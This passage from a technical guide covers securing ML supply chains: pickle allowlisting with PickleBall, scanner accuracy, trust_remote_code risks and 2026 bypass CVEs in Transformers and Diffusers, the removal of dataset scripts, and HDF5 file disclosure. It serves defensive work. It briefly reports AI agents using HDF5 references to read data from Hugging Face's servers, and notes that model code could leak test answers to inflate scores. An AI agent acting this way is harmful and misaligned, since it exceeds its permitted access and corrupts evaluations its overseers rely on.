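3. If it does not, PickleBall permits files to import the class, and adds the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
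4. The analysis ends when the queue is empty. No class enters the queue twice, so the process cannot go round in circles.

The result is a policy with one list of what a file may import and a much shorter list of functions it may call. For the flair library, the policy permits 1,186 imports but only 62 calls. Keeping the lists separate limits the damage when the analysis permits too much, because a file can do little with a class it can import but not call.

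PickleBall then replaces Python's pickle module while the model loads. It stops loading when it reaches a call to a function that the policy doesn't permit. If the file imports something the policy doesn't list, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if something later tries to use it. This helps because many models contain leftovers from training that aren't needed for making predictions, such as the settings of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusted the weights). With placeholders, 17 of the 18 flair models loaded, compared with none under PyTorch's list.

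Making a policy took a median of 14 seconds on a laptop and never more than 30. A library needs a new policy only when it changes.

### How PickleBall performed

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on the 252 benign models and 84 malicious ones. Of the malicious models, 82 came from earlier searches of Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two. PickleBall stopped all 84 under every library's policy. It loaded 201 of the benign models (79.8%), and each gave the same output on a test input as it did when loaded without restrictions.

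Of the 51 benign models PickleBall refused, 44 were YOLO models whose files used inconsistent names for the same classes. Better handling of names might allow it to accept many of them. PickleBall did not outperform PyTorch's restricted loader on every library. It refused two of the eight models from MeloTTS, a speech library, because they opened another pickle file when they ran, while PyTorch's loader accepted all eight.

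PickleBall added an average of 2.62% to the time spent reading the pickle, with a median delay of 0.42 milliseconds, compared with a version of the pickle module written in Python. The relative slowdown would be larger for a program that normally uses the faster C version, but a delay of this size hardly matters for a job that loads a model once and runs it for hours.

Ali and Case later ran several scanners on the same 336 files. The table combines their results with those of Kellas and colleagues.

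| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught or stopped, of 84 | Benign files flagged or refused, of 252 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | Denylist | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Denylist and allowlist | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Inspection of the file | 82 | 91 |
| Fickling | Allowlist, used as a scanner | 2 | 252 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model and watches it | 47 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One allowlist for all models | 84 | 95 |
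| PickleBall | An allowlist for each library | 84 | 51 |

These files are an imperfect test. Ali and Case found that one of the 84 files labelled malicious contains nothing harmful, and Qin and colleagues independently found the same. Another 16 only print text, which largely explains ModelShield's low score, because it reports only harmful behaviour. Fickling's score depends on how researchers run it and count its failures. Qin and colleagues, whose benchmark includes the same 336 files, report that Fickling missed only 1.2% of the malicious files it could scan, though they too found that it flagged nearly every benign one.

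A perfect score for stopping malicious files also means little by itself. DynaHug, another tool Ali and Case tested, flagged all 84 malicious files because it flagged every file in the collection.

### What PickleBall leaves open

PickleBall limits which functions a file can call, but not the order in which it calls them or the inputs it supplies. An attacker might be able to do harm using only permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack and left the question to future research. Their test couldn't show whether one is possible, because the malicious files were not designed to get past PickleBall's policies.

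The user also has to know which library and class a model belongs to, and has to trust that library. The analysis has to infer the types of values in Python code, which often doesn't state them. For five of the 16 libraries, the researchers had to edit between about 10 and 100 lines of source code by hand before the analysis would work. For PyTorch's own components, they fell back on PyTorch's existing allowlist. PickleBall is a promising design for a team that can maintain it, and would be easier to adopt if libraries published policies with each release, as Kellas and colleagues suggest.

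Like conversion to safetensors, PickleBall does nothing about a model that someone has trained to misbehave.

### Why most alarms are false

Scanner results are easy to misread because malicious files are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hub holds 1,000,000 files, 1,000 of them malicious, and that a scanner flags 95% of the malicious files and 1% of the harmless ones.

| Invented example | Malicious | Honest | Total |
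| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scanner raises an alarm | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Scanner reports nothing | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The scanner misses 50 malicious files. It also raises 10,940 alarms, of which 950, or about 9%, are real. Most of the alarms are false, even though the scanner flags only 1% of harmless files, because there are 999 harmless files for every malicious one. If a reviewer needed 15 minutes for each alarm, checking them all would take 2,735 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

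Ali and Case ran the four file-reading scanners on 10,000 Hugging Face models, and 565 models were flagged by at least one scanner. Manual inspection confirmed that eight of these, about 1.4%, were malicious. Combining scanners makes them less likely to miss a malicious model, but it also increases the number of false alarms. ModelShield detected five of the eight. Two of the others crashed before their harmful code could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further.

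An alarm is still worth investigating. In the invented example, a flagged file is about 87 times as likely to be malicious as a file picked at random. A team that loads ten outside models a month can look into every alarm or choose another model. But a hub that deleted every flagged file would also remove thousands of harmless ones.

### Acting on a clean scan

In the same example, a file that passes the scan has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being malicious, down from 1 in 1,000 before it. These odds apply to a file picked at random. Ali and Case, however, assume that attackers know the scanners' limits and can test a file on those scanners before publishing it. The 95% detection rate no longer applies to an attacker who does this, and a clean result may be almost no evidence that the file is safe.

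A clean scan means that one version of a scanner read one file and found nothing that its rules treat as dangerous. The scanner may not have read everything the loader will read, and the functions it permits may be harmful in combination. The scan also doesn't cover the trained model's behaviour, Python files elsewhere in the repository, or later revisions of the same file. A file with no warning on its hub page may not have been scanned at all. Qin and colleagues found 685 pickle files on Hugging Face with no valid scan result.

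For these reasons, a clean scan should never justify turning off restricted loading. A team can use scanners to reject files early and to decide which ones a person should examine. It should record the scanner's version and the file's hash with each result. If a file passes the scan but the restricted loader blocks it, someone should find out which function the loader blocked and why the model needs it. Until then, the file needs the same isolation as a pickle awaiting conversion.

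## Deciding whether to run code that comes with a model

Restricted loaders and most hub scanners deal with the weights file. A custom model also comes with remote code, which is Python files in its repository that run on the user's machine during loading. In Transformers and several related libraries, the user permits this with the trust_remote_code option, which is off by default.

### Why new architectures come with Python files

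Each architecture built into Transformers has two main source files in the library. According to Hugging Face's *Customizing models*, one defines the settings the architecture accepts, such as the number of layers, and the other defines the layers and the calculation that connects them. Anyone who creates a new architecture has to write both files and usually uploads them with the weights.

According to Siddiq and colleagues, the reasons for custom code include new ways of encoding word positions, new forms of attention (the mechanism by which a language model relates the words in a text to one another), and data preparation for specialised fields. Some authors also write code to make better use of particular hardware. The maintainers of Transformers may later add a popular architecture to the library, but people who want to test a model in its first week can't wait for that.

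Custom code also spreads through copying. When someone fine-tunes a custom model and publishes the result, the new repository needs the same Python files, and the new author can change them. On Hugging Face, new repositories with custom code rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. Based mainly on the timing, Siddiq and colleagues attribute the peak to the release of Llama 4 and Qwen 3 that month, which they say prompted volunteers to publish thousands of adapted versions.

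### What happens when the user gives permission

Loading a custom model with trust_remote_code turned on involves these steps.

1. Transformers downloads the model's configuration file. For a custom model, the file lists which Python file and class define each component. It can refer to a different repository from the one that holds the weights.
2. The library checks whether the user has turned the option on. If not, and it has no version of the architecture of its own, it asks for permission or stops with an error.
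3. With permission, the library downloads the Python files and copies them into a cache folder.
4. Python imports the files. This runs any instructions outside the files' functions, before the library has built a model.
5. The library uses the imported classes to build the model and fills it with the trained weights. The author's code runs again whenever the model produces an answer.

The option controls only whether the code runs and doesn't limit what the code does afterwards. Python has no internal barrier between a library and the files it imports, and the operating system treats them all as one program with the user's permissions.

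A safe weight format doesn't protect users from other code in the repository. A repository can contain a sound safetensors file next to a harmful Python file, and the Python file runs first. Hugging Face tells users to take extra care with custom models even though the hub scans every repository for malware. Siddiq and colleagues ran four of the scanners used for models and uploads (ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit) on the repositories they collected. None reported anything in the code that runs during loading, but this is weak evidence that the code is harmless because these tools mostly inspect model files, not the accompanying Python code.

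### Custom code on five hubs

Siddiq and colleagues' study, published in January 2026, is the broadest survey of this code so far. They collected the file lists of every model repository on five hubs and found about 46,000 repositories with either a "custom code" tag or Python files with the names that loaders expect. They also compared the hubs' safeguards as of October 2025.

| Hub | Model repositories | With custom code | Who can publish | Automatic scanning | Warnings about custom code |
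| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | Anyone | On every upload | On the website and during loading |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | Anyone | None documented | None documented |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | Anyone | None documented | Only after download |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | Authors whose code the maintainers have reviewed | None documented | None documented |
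| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | Anyone | None documented | A prompt during loading |

These counts are approximate. A repository can contain a file with a suitable name that its model no longer needs, perhaps because the library has since added support for the architecture. The total also includes duplicates. OpenCSG gained 3,863 repositories with custom code in August 2024, after it introduced a feature for copying repositories from other hubs.

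The hubs differ most in who checks the code before users run it. OpenMMLab's maintainers review each contribution to its 16 repositories, which would hardly be possible with two million. Hugging Face relies on automatic scans, and its "verified" badge confirms an organisation's identity, not the safety of its code. None of the five hubs provides a comprehensive sandbox for custom code during loading, so users have to contain it themselves.

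### What the code analysis found

A repository often contains scripts unrelated to loading. To exclude these, Siddiq and colleagues started from the files that a loader opens first and traced which other functions those files could call. Of 128,487 Python files, 67,009 could run during loading.

They then used Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL, three static analysers that search source code for risky patterns without running it. They also used YARA, with 7,657 public rules, to compare files with signatures of known malware and other recognisable content. The table below shows the results for Hugging Face. The percentages in the last column are shares of each tool's alerts.

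| Tool | Repositories flagged | Most common alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.70%) | An "assert" statement, which stops the program if a condition is false (78%) |
| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.60%) | NumPy functions in PyTorch code (42%) |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.16%) | A comparison whose duration might reveal a secret (98%) |
| YARA | 2,562 (6.98%) | The signature of a 3D graphics format (83%) |

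Most of these alerts are little help in deciding whether to load a model. Assert statements are a poor way to check input, but they rarely help an attacker. Many of the alerts about secrets are probably mistakes, because a tool that relies on variable names can easily confuse a language model's tokens, which are pieces of text, with the credentials that most software calls tokens. Siddiq and colleagues cite a precision of 90.79% for Bandit, but that figure comes from earlier work on other code.

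Some of the rarer alerts matter more. Among the Semgrep alerts in a standard category of weakness, 65% involved opening untrusted saved objects, often pickles, and 19% involved evaluating text as code. Bandit also found 3,803 unsafe downloads from the hub, in which the code fetches a file without specifying a fixed revision. In these cases, an honest author's code might open or fetch something harmful supplied by a third party. On PyTorch Hub, where Bandit flagged 12 of the 26 repositories, the most common weakness was in code that starts operating system commands.

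The percentages of repositories that static analysers flag don't estimate how many are malicious. Analysers report patterns that someone might be able to exploit under the right conditions, and most people who write such code mean no harm. An analyser may also find no weakness in a malicious program, because a program that reads a password file and sends it to a stranger can consist entirely of ordinary, well-written functions.

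YARA, the tool best suited to finding attacks, found no clear evidence of any. Apart from the graphics format, its most common matches on Hugging Face were for code that appeared to check for a virtual machine. Malware does this to avoid analysis, but some legitimate software does it too. The study says in its results section that these matches do not confirm malicious behaviour, but calls them malicious code in its conclusion. The evidence given supports the first statement. Signatures match only what somebody has already described, so the study cannot rule out new or well-hidden attacks.

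### What developers misunderstand

Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 discussions about trust_remote_code and its PyTorch Hub equivalent, most of them from GitHub. Some developers thought the option only let the library read a model's metadata. Others believed that fixing the model's revision also gave permission to run its code, or that giving permission also fixed the revision. Many didn't know which files would run or whether anything would isolate them.

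Other complaints explain why people turn the option on without much thought. Some tools built on Transformers don't pass the user's choice to the library, so loading fails with an unhelpful error. A developer who has spent an hour on such an error may well turn the option on everywhere. Some managed cloud services and public leaderboards forbid remote code, and developers respond by copying the repository and editing its files until the model loads, which may avoid the option but doesn't make the code safer.

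The researchers found these discussions by searching for the options' names, so the sample shows what kinds of confusion exist but not how common they are. Two researchers judged which posts were relevant, with only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement), and a senior colleague settled their differences.

### When refusing permission did not work

A user who leaves trust_remote_code off expects the library not to run a repository's code. In 2026, security researchers disclosed several flaws in Hugging Face's libraries that let that code run anyway.

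One was CVE-2026-4372, the flaw in which a crafted configuration file made Transformers fetch and run code from another repository. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, traces it in *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* to two parts of the library. The first copied nearly everything in the configuration file into the model's settings, including entries meant only for internal use. The second used one of those internal settings to decide whether to download extra code that speeds up calculations, but it never checked trust_remote_code, because the developers had guarded only the usual route for custom code and overlooked this one.

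The official record, the CVE Program's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution* (2026), lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected by the flaw and rates its severity 7.8 out of 10. Pluto Security gives a narrower range, from 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, and says the flaw worked only if the user had installed the optional kernels package. Both list 5.3.0 as the fixed version. In a May 2026 assessment included in the official record, CISA recorded no exploitation.

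Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions in the 27 weeks around the period of exposure. That figure greatly overstates how many machines were at risk, because the kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period and automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. But kernels tends to be installed on machines with graphics processors, which are also the ones that run training and evaluation jobs.

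The fix came on 4 March 2026, nine days after the first report. The CVE entry followed 81 days later. In the meantime, the release notes listed "a security vulnerability" among routine repairs and did not indicate its severity. A team that upgrades only in response to security advisories would have kept the flawed version for almost three months after the fix.

A second Transformers flaw, CVE-2026-5241, affected the code that loads LightGlue, a model for matching points between two images. OSV's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution* (2026) explains that in version 5.2.0, the loading code replaced the user's choice about whether to run a repository's code with a value from the repository's own configuration. The model's author could therefore allow the code to run regardless of what the user had chosen.

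### Three flaws in Diffusers

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, has about 7 million downloads a month. Three CVE entries from 2026 describe ways to bypass its trust_remote_code setting. All three list 0.38.0, which Hugging Face released on 30 April, as the fixed version.

The first entry, CVE-2026-44513, covers three related cases. OSV's *Diffusers has a trust_remote_code bypass* (2026) explains that the developers had put the permission check inside the function that downloads a model. When a user loaded a model from a local folder, the library had nothing to download, so it skipped the check. In another case, the weights and the custom code came from different repositories, and the library checked only the one with the weights.

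The second, CVE-2026-44827, arose because the check and the loader had different rules for recognising custom code, so a repository could contain a file that the check ignored and the loader ran. NVD's *CVE-2026-44827 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes the mismatch to the way the loader built a file name when the user had not asked for any custom code.

In the third flaw, CVE-2026-45804, the library validated a model's files and later loaded them from a folder whose contents could have changed in between, according to the CVE Program's *Diffusers* (2026). Zaban and Shani, who discovered this flaw and the previous one for the security company Zafran, measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds in their tests (*FaceHugger*, 2026). An attacker would have to change the repository within that gap, and only a first or forced download was vulnerable. Partly for this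 reason, the flaw's official score is 7.5, lower than the 8.8 given to the other two.

Zaban and Shani found a similar gap in Transformers that affects users who have given permission. Some loading functions looked up the repository's newest revision again when they fetched the Python files, so the code that ran could be newer than the configuration the library had just read. The library printed a warning about the new files but ran them anyway. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the problem. Choosing an exact revision for the code closes the gap, which is another reason to do so even when the user trusts the author.

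### Files saved before the user consents

The flaw in CERT/CC's note of 1 September 2026 is milder. It let a repository's Python file into the local cache before the user had consented, but the file did not run without consent. On 24 September, CERT/CC corrected the range of affected versions to 4.57.0 through 5.16.1. Version 5.17.0, released on 9 September, contains the fix. Any automatic check based on the original range, which ended at 5.8.1, should be updated because it would wrongly pass versions 5.9.0 through 5.16.1.

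Hugging Face disputes how serious the flaw is. Public databases score it 7.8, on the assumption that an attacker could take full control of the user's data, while Hugging Face proposes 4.3 because the code doesn't run without consent. The company also rejects CERT/CC's warning that a later, trusted load might accidentally use the saved file. Each cached file's name includes a fingerprint of the exact revision it came from, so a file from one repository on the hub cannot replace a file from another. This argument is good, and nobody has published a demonstration that contradicts it. The lower score fits the known facts better.

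The flaw's history is more worrying than its severity. Versions 4.52 through 4.56.2 of Transformers checked for permission first, but a change in 4.57.0 reversed the order. In the 4.57 series, loading a repository that contained such a file saved the file. From 5.0.0, the file was saved only if the user's program asked for the custom feature.

### Why the same mistake keeps appearing

| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in | How the check and the action came apart |
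| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers before 5.3.0 | 5.3.0 | A second route for downloading code had no check |
| CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | The check was part of downloading, and some loads skipped it or used a second repository |
| CVE-2026-44827 | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | The check and the loader recognised custom code differently |
| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | The files could change after the check |
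| CVE-2026-80047 (the CERT/CC note) | Transformers 4.57.0 through 5.16.1 | 5.17.0 | The library saved the file before the check, but did not run it |

In all of these, one part of the library checks whether custom code may run, and a different part fetches or runs it. The two parts can differ in which files they treat as code or which repository they identify as the source. A programmer adding a new feature can also create a way to reach the second part without going through the check.

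The Diffusers developers moved the check into the function that fetches all custom code, from the hub or the local disk. This is a sound repair because any new feature that uses the function gets the check automatically. The Transformers developers did something similar for CVE-2026-4372 and now require permission for any speed-up code from outside an official collection. They also blocked two internal settings by name. Pluto Security would prefer an allowlist to this second measure, which is a denylist.

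Even a well-placed check is only a condition in the library's own code, so if a programmer forgets it, no other layer stops the import. PyTorch's restricted loader failed in a similar way in 2025. Pluto Security concludes that pipeline owners should assume any model-loading function can run outside code, whatever its safety options. That is a reasonable rule for machines that hold valuable credentials.

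The option is still worth leaving off, because that blocks the direct, documented way for any model author to run code without finding a flaw. The known ways around this protection require outdated software, and some also require an optional package or good timing. Judging by these records, a pipeline that relies on this protection needs at least Transformers 5.17.0 and Diffusers 0.38.0.

### Choosing what to do with a custom model

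The easiest policy is to refuse models that need remote code. A team that only needs a capable model can nearly always find one with a standard architecture. This policy requires no security expertise and is easy to enforce in an automated job. It suits an evaluation team less well, because the team's results will leave out models that its readers may be most curious about.

If the library has its own version of the architecture, the user can load the same weights with the option off. The library's maintainers have reviewed that code, and many other people run it. Developers in Siddiq and colleagues' sample often asked for a built-in version. It may arrive weeks after the model, or never. It can also differ from the author's code in small ways that affect the results, so the team should compare a few of its test scores with the published ones. The option must be off, because turning it on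 can make the library use the repository's files instead of its own. An old setting left in a shared script could turn it on unnoticed.

A team that needs the author's code can review it and then pin that revision, so that the reviewed files are the ones that run. The reviewer should start from the files listed in the configuration and follow every import, including imports of outside packages. Code that defines a neural network mostly does arithmetic on arrays, so it has little reason to contact other computers, start programs, look for passwords or decode hidden text. The reviewer should ask the author to explain any code that does. Static analysers can help find such lines.

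The revision has to cover all the code. If the configuration refers to Python files in a second repository, those files can still change after the revision of the first is fixed. Transformers has a separate setting for the revision of the code. The reviewer should also look for downloads in the code, like the thousands that Bandit flagged, because an unchanged file can still fetch the latest version of something else. Each new revision needs another review, usually only of the lines that changed.

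Users still need to read a repository's code even if the repository is popular. Pluto Security describes a malicious Hugging Face repository that reached the top of the site's trending list in 2026, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. It contained a program that stole browser data and login keys. The repository became popular before Hugging Face removed it, even though victims had to start the program themselves, which is a more suspicious step than loading a model.

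Reviewers can miss malicious code, especially when a skilled attacker has made it look innocent. Running the model in isolation, without credentials or a network connection, limits the damage if that happens. It also protects against undisclosed flaws, including those in the permission check. But the model's code can still access everything inside the isolated environment. In an evaluation job, this may include the test questions and correct answers. The same code calculates the model's responses, so it could return those answers and inflate the test score even in isolation.

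For most pipelines, it is sensible to look for a built-in version first and refuse the model if there is none. An exception should require both a review and isolation, because each protects against failures that the other does not. A team that cannot review Python code can still run the model in isolation, as long as it treats the outputs as unverified claims by the model's author and destroys the environment afterwards.

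Whoever grants an exception should turn the option on for one model at one revision, in the job that needs it rather than in a shared settings file. Copying the repository to a company server does not change who wrote the code. The Diffusers developers learned this from CVE-2026-44513. A later Transformers change, Hugging Face's *Require trust_remote_code to run a local-directory custom_generate*, closed a similar gap in which the library ran code from a local folder without requiring permission. Datasets could once include their own Python scripts in much the same way, and permission to run a model's code should not extend to those scripts.

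## Loading and converting datasets

Until 2025, a dataset on Hugging Face could include a Python program that prepared its rows, and the company's datasets library would run that program on the user's machine. Current versions of the library do not run these programs. Most datasets never needed one, but some well-known benchmarks did, and people who want to run them are often tempted to install an older version of the library.

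### What a loading script did

Some datasets are nested rather than tabular. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, is stored as JSON, with questions inside paragraphs and paragraphs inside articles. A general-purpose loader can't determine that each question should become a row. Hugging Face's *Create a dataset loading script* describes a solution in which the dataset's author wrote a Python file and uploaded it with the data. Loading then took these steps:

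1. The library looked for a Python file with the same name as the repository, downloaded it and ran it.
2. The script described the columns and the type of value in each. A script could also offer several datasets under one name, as the SuperGLUE script did for its collection of language tests.
3. The script supplied the addresses of the data files, either in the repository or on any other website. The library downloaded and unpacked them.
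4. The script read each file and produced the rows. For SQuAD, this meant going through every article and paragraph and producing one row per question.
5. The library saved the rows on disk for later use.

The script ran with the user's permissions from the start, just like the Python files of a custom model, so it could do more than prepare data. It also made results harder to reproduce. Choosing an exact revision of the repository fixed the script but not the files it downloaded from other websites, so whoever controlled those websites could change the benchmark.

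### From a warning to removal

Early versions of the library gave users no choice about running a dataset's script. If a dataset had one, the library downloaded and executed it, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets documentation* from that period.

Version 2.16 of the datasets library, released in late 2023, added a trust_remote_code option. At first, according to Hugging Face's *huggingface/datasets 2.16.0*, the library still ran scripts by default but now printed a warning, which users could silence by turning the option on. They could refuse scripts through a separate setting. The release also reduced the need for scripts by loading a ready-made table wherever Hugging Face had produced one.

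Hugging Face announced that consent would become mandatory in the next major version, 3.0, but it removed the default consent earlier, in version 2.20, in June 2024. The release notes for version 4.0, released in 2025, list the change "Remove scripts altogether". That version also removed the consent option, which was no longer needed.

| Version of the datasets library | What happens to a dataset's script |
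| --- | --- |
| Before 2.16 | Runs without a warning |
| 2.16 to 2.19 | Runs with a warning, unless the user has refused scripts or the library can use a ready-made table |
| 2.20 to 3.6 | Runs only if the user turns on trust_remote_code |
| 4.0 and later | Does not run; loading stops with an error |

Removing support for dataset scripts gives stronger protection than the consent checks in Transformers and Diffusers, because a library that cannot run outside code has no check for an attacker to get around. Users lose little freedom. Programmers can still write their own preparation code and call it directly, according to a reply in the forum thread *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*. They just have to obtain and run the code themselves.

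### The 2024 scan of models and scripts

Attackers had already used dataset scripts by then. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) scanned 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets from Hugging Face, 179.4 terabytes in all. This monitoring, mentioned earlier, found 91 malicious models in three months. It ran on a copy of the hub inside Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company.

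Only 6,578 of the datasets (3.73%) had a loading script. The researchers' scanner, MalHug, searched these scripts for functions that an attacker might use, such as those that start programs or contact other computers. It then traced how data moved through the code and would flag, for example, a script that read the machine's settings and passed them to a network request. People reviewed the remaining scripts and concluded that nine were malicious.

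One of the nine stole saved passwords and cookies from Chrome and sent them to a remote server. Another sent out the user's name and details of the operating system and running programs. The researchers counted some harmless demonstrations as malicious, and the totals of 91 and nine don't separate these from real attacks.

Whether datasets were safer than models depends on which datasets are counted. MalHug found malicious scripts in about 1 in 19,600 datasets and malicious files in about 1 in 7,800 model repositories. But it could analyse only datasets that contained scripts, and about 1 in 730 of those was malicious. A user who ran an unfamiliar script was therefore taking a larger risk than the first figure suggests. Nine malicious datasets are too few for a precise rate, and the scan could have missed scripts that hid their purpose well.

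Model scanners would not have helped that user. Zhao and colleagues compared MalHug with five other tools, including PickleScan, ModelScan and Hugging Face's pickle scan, and none of those five examined dataset scripts.

### Plain tables instead of programs

Hugging Face asks authors to replace a script with data files in a standard format. For tables, it usually recommends Parquet, which stores each column's values together, along with its name and type. A program can so read one column without reading the others, which saves time on large datasets. The author processes the data once, before publishing, and users receive the finished rows. A few lines of settings in the repository can sort the files into training and test sets.

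Like safetensors files, Parquet files hold values rather than Python code. CSV, JSON and plain text serve the same purpose for smaller datasets. The parsers for all these formats still need security updates, and images, audio and video need more complicated parsers. Version 4.0, which removed scripts, also switched audio and video decoding to a library that depends on FFmpeg, a large collection of media software. Pipelines that handle only text don't need to install FFmpeg.

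An archive can also contain files in a riskier format than its own. Since version 2.20, the datasets library has accepted PyTorch tensor files inside WebDataset archives, which bundle many small files for training. These tensor files usually contain a pickle, so the advice about restricted loading applies to some datasets as well as to models.

According to Hugging Face's *Data Studio*, the hub automatically converts the first 5 gigabytes of every dataset to Parquet, unless the author has already used that format. Most test sets are far smaller than this, so their converted copies are complete, but a training set's copy may be partial. Hugging Face expects the first 5 gigabytes to represent the whole dataset accurately, but they do so only if the author has shuffled the rows. If the files are ordered by date, language or difficulty, a job that uses a partial copy will train on unrepresentative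 data. The dataset's page shows a notice when the viewer is partial, but an automated job won't read it.

Some data cannot be moved to the hub. In *Dataset Viewer for dataset with downloadable data*, a PeerQA author explained that the code for this set of questions about scientific papers had to download and process material that the project could not host. Users of such a dataset have to fetch and prepare the material on their own machines. The dataset's author can still publish a preparation program for users to read and run deliberately, which is better than a library running it without their noticing.

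### Benchmarks that stopped loading

CoNLL-2003 is a benchmark for finding the names of people, places and organisations in news text. Tutorials have used it for years, and its repository contained a loading script. The usual line of code for loading the dataset fails under version 4.0 of the library, which finds the script and stops with an error message that scripts are no longer supported.

A user who got this error asked for help in the forum thread *Cannot load Conll2003*. One suggestion was to load a script-free copy of the dataset published by lhoestq, the developer who had removed script support from the library. The other was to install version 3.6.0 or earlier of the library. The user loaded the copy, and it worked.

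Reinstalling the old library also works and uses the original repository, but it means that any dataset loaded with that installation can run scripts again. Version 3.6 requires permission first, but anyone who has downgraded to run a script will give it, perhaps in a settings file that other jobs share. A rule that accepts any version below 4.0 is worse because it leaves in place any installed version from before 2.20, which runs scripts by default.

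Shared tools can spread the old version further. ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lm-eval* records that lm-evaluation-harness, the program in the earlier evaluation example, temporarily required a version below 4.0 so that the consent option would keep working. People who installed the harness during that period got an older datasets library even if none of their benchmarks needed a script. The harness has since been updated for version 4.0, but environments built before the update may still contain the old library.

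The copy is the safer fix, although it means trusting a different publisher. The part of a dataset's name before the slash identifies an account, and anyone can upload a table under the name of a famous benchmark. Before using a copy of CoNLL-2003, a team should check who published it, choose an exact revision, and compare the number of sentences in each split with the original. It should also check the labels, which datasets often store as numbers. A copy that numbers them differently will ruin the score without causing an error.

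Some benchmarks had no replacement ready. In *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, NelsonGc reported that GAIA, a test of AI assistants, no longer loaded. A maintainer replied that there was no time to convert it and invited others to help. The evaluation project lighteval has been republishing benchmarks such as PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, as Parquet tables. Once someone has carefully converted a benchmark this way, other users don't need to run its script.

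A team that cannot find a copy can read the script to learn how the original files fit together, download those files directly, and write its own short program to turn them into rows. For a dataset like SQuAD, this takes perhaps a dozen lines. If the script is too complicated for that, the team can run it once on a temporary machine with the old library and save the result as Parquet. The precautions for converting a pickle apply here too, except that many scripts need a network connection to fetch their data, in which case the machine should be able to reach only the sites that hold it.

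### Data files that point outside themselves

A dataset with no Python in it can still make a loader do something its user did not intend. Some formats let a file refer to another file for part of its contents. A loader that follows the reference will open the other file and return its contents as data.

HDF5, the scientific format behind the Keras file-disclosure flaw described earlier, has several features of this type. Heber (2026), the executive director of the HDF Group, which maintains the format, explains that an HDF5 file can keep its raw values in external files, link to objects in other HDF5 files, or assemble one array from pieces stored in several of them. These features are useful in a laboratory where the same people own all the files, but they are dangerous when a stranger chooses which files are referenced and the loader has permission to read private files.

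The result is file disclosure. Heber stresses that HDF5 does not run an attacker's code when it follows such a pointer, and that the feature works as documented. A scanner that looks for dangerous functions would therefore find none.

HDF5 can also load plugins, which add features to the library. Heber advises the same caution with plugins as with external storage. Plugins are programs, so a machine that reads outside files should have only the plugins its owner has chosen.

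After attackers used external storage against Hugging Face, the company changed how its dataset software handles these references. The HDF5 library did not change, so other programs that read HDF5 files still need their own protection. Heber recommends that they reject external storage unless they need it and run with access to as few files as possible. A tool that inspects files should list the references without following them. The HDF Group also sees a need for a mode for untrusted files that would deny access to outside resources by default. Until such a mode exists, the simplest protection for most pipelines is to convert HDF5 data to a self-contained table, using a converter that doesn't follow the references either.

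The same principle applies to tables that contain file names or web addresses. Many image collections, for example, list the location of each picture instead of storing it. The table is harmless until a program opens those locations, and that program should accept only the folders or websites its owner expects.

### Processing on a hub's servers

A researcher who loads a dataset on a laptop can choose it and inspect it first, but a hub's servers open files that nobody there has chosen. Hugging Face's *Dataset viewer* describes a service that converts the hub's datasets to Parquet and prepares their rows and statistics in advance so that the website can show them immediately. When someone uploads a dataset, a worker (a server process that handles such files automatically) opens whatever that person has supplied.

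A consent option cannot protect a worker, because no user is there to refuse. File disclosure also matters more on a server, because the hub's viewer displays the table's rows, whereas a table on a researcher's laptop usually stays there. An attacker can therefore upload a file and read the disclosed data on the dataset's page. OpenAI's agents used HDF5 files in this way against Hugging Face in July 2026.

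Hugging Face had already faced this problem with dataset scripts. Its staff explained in the thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution* that they had turned the viewer off for datasets with scripts because "some people were abusing it". They offered to make exceptions for popular datasets, with over 100 likes or downloads as a guide, but this weakened the policy because a hundred downloads are easy to generate. The company had stopped running most third-party scripts on its own machines, but its library still ran them by default on users' machines until version 2.20 made consent mandatory.

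Many organisations run workers of their own without thinking of them as such. Examples include a labelling tool that previews uploaded files, a public leaderboard that accepts test sets from its users, and a nightly job that fetches the newest revision of a benchmark. Someone once decided to trust that benchmark, but the job loads each later revision without anyone making that decision again. Pinning the revision means that a person decides when to accept a new one. A service that must accept new files automatically should accept only a short list of formats and open each file in a process that can read that file and nothing else of value.

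### How to admit a dataset

The following procedure suits a team using an outside dataset for training or evaluation. For a small table in Parquet or CSV, most of it takes a few minutes.

1. Choose an exact revision and look at its list of files before loading anything. Note the publisher, and if the dataset is a copy, find the original.
2. Check the version of the datasets library in the environment that will do the loading. It should be 4.0 or later, and preferably current. Hugging Face's *datasets 5.2.0* (2026) dates from 9 November.
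3. If the repository contains a loading script, look for a trustworthy copy without one. Otherwise, write a new parser for the original files or run the script once on a temporary machine, as described above. Do not downgrade the library in a shared environment.
4. Download only the data files that the job needs. Leave out settings files that contain templates until someone has checked how the loader evaluates them.
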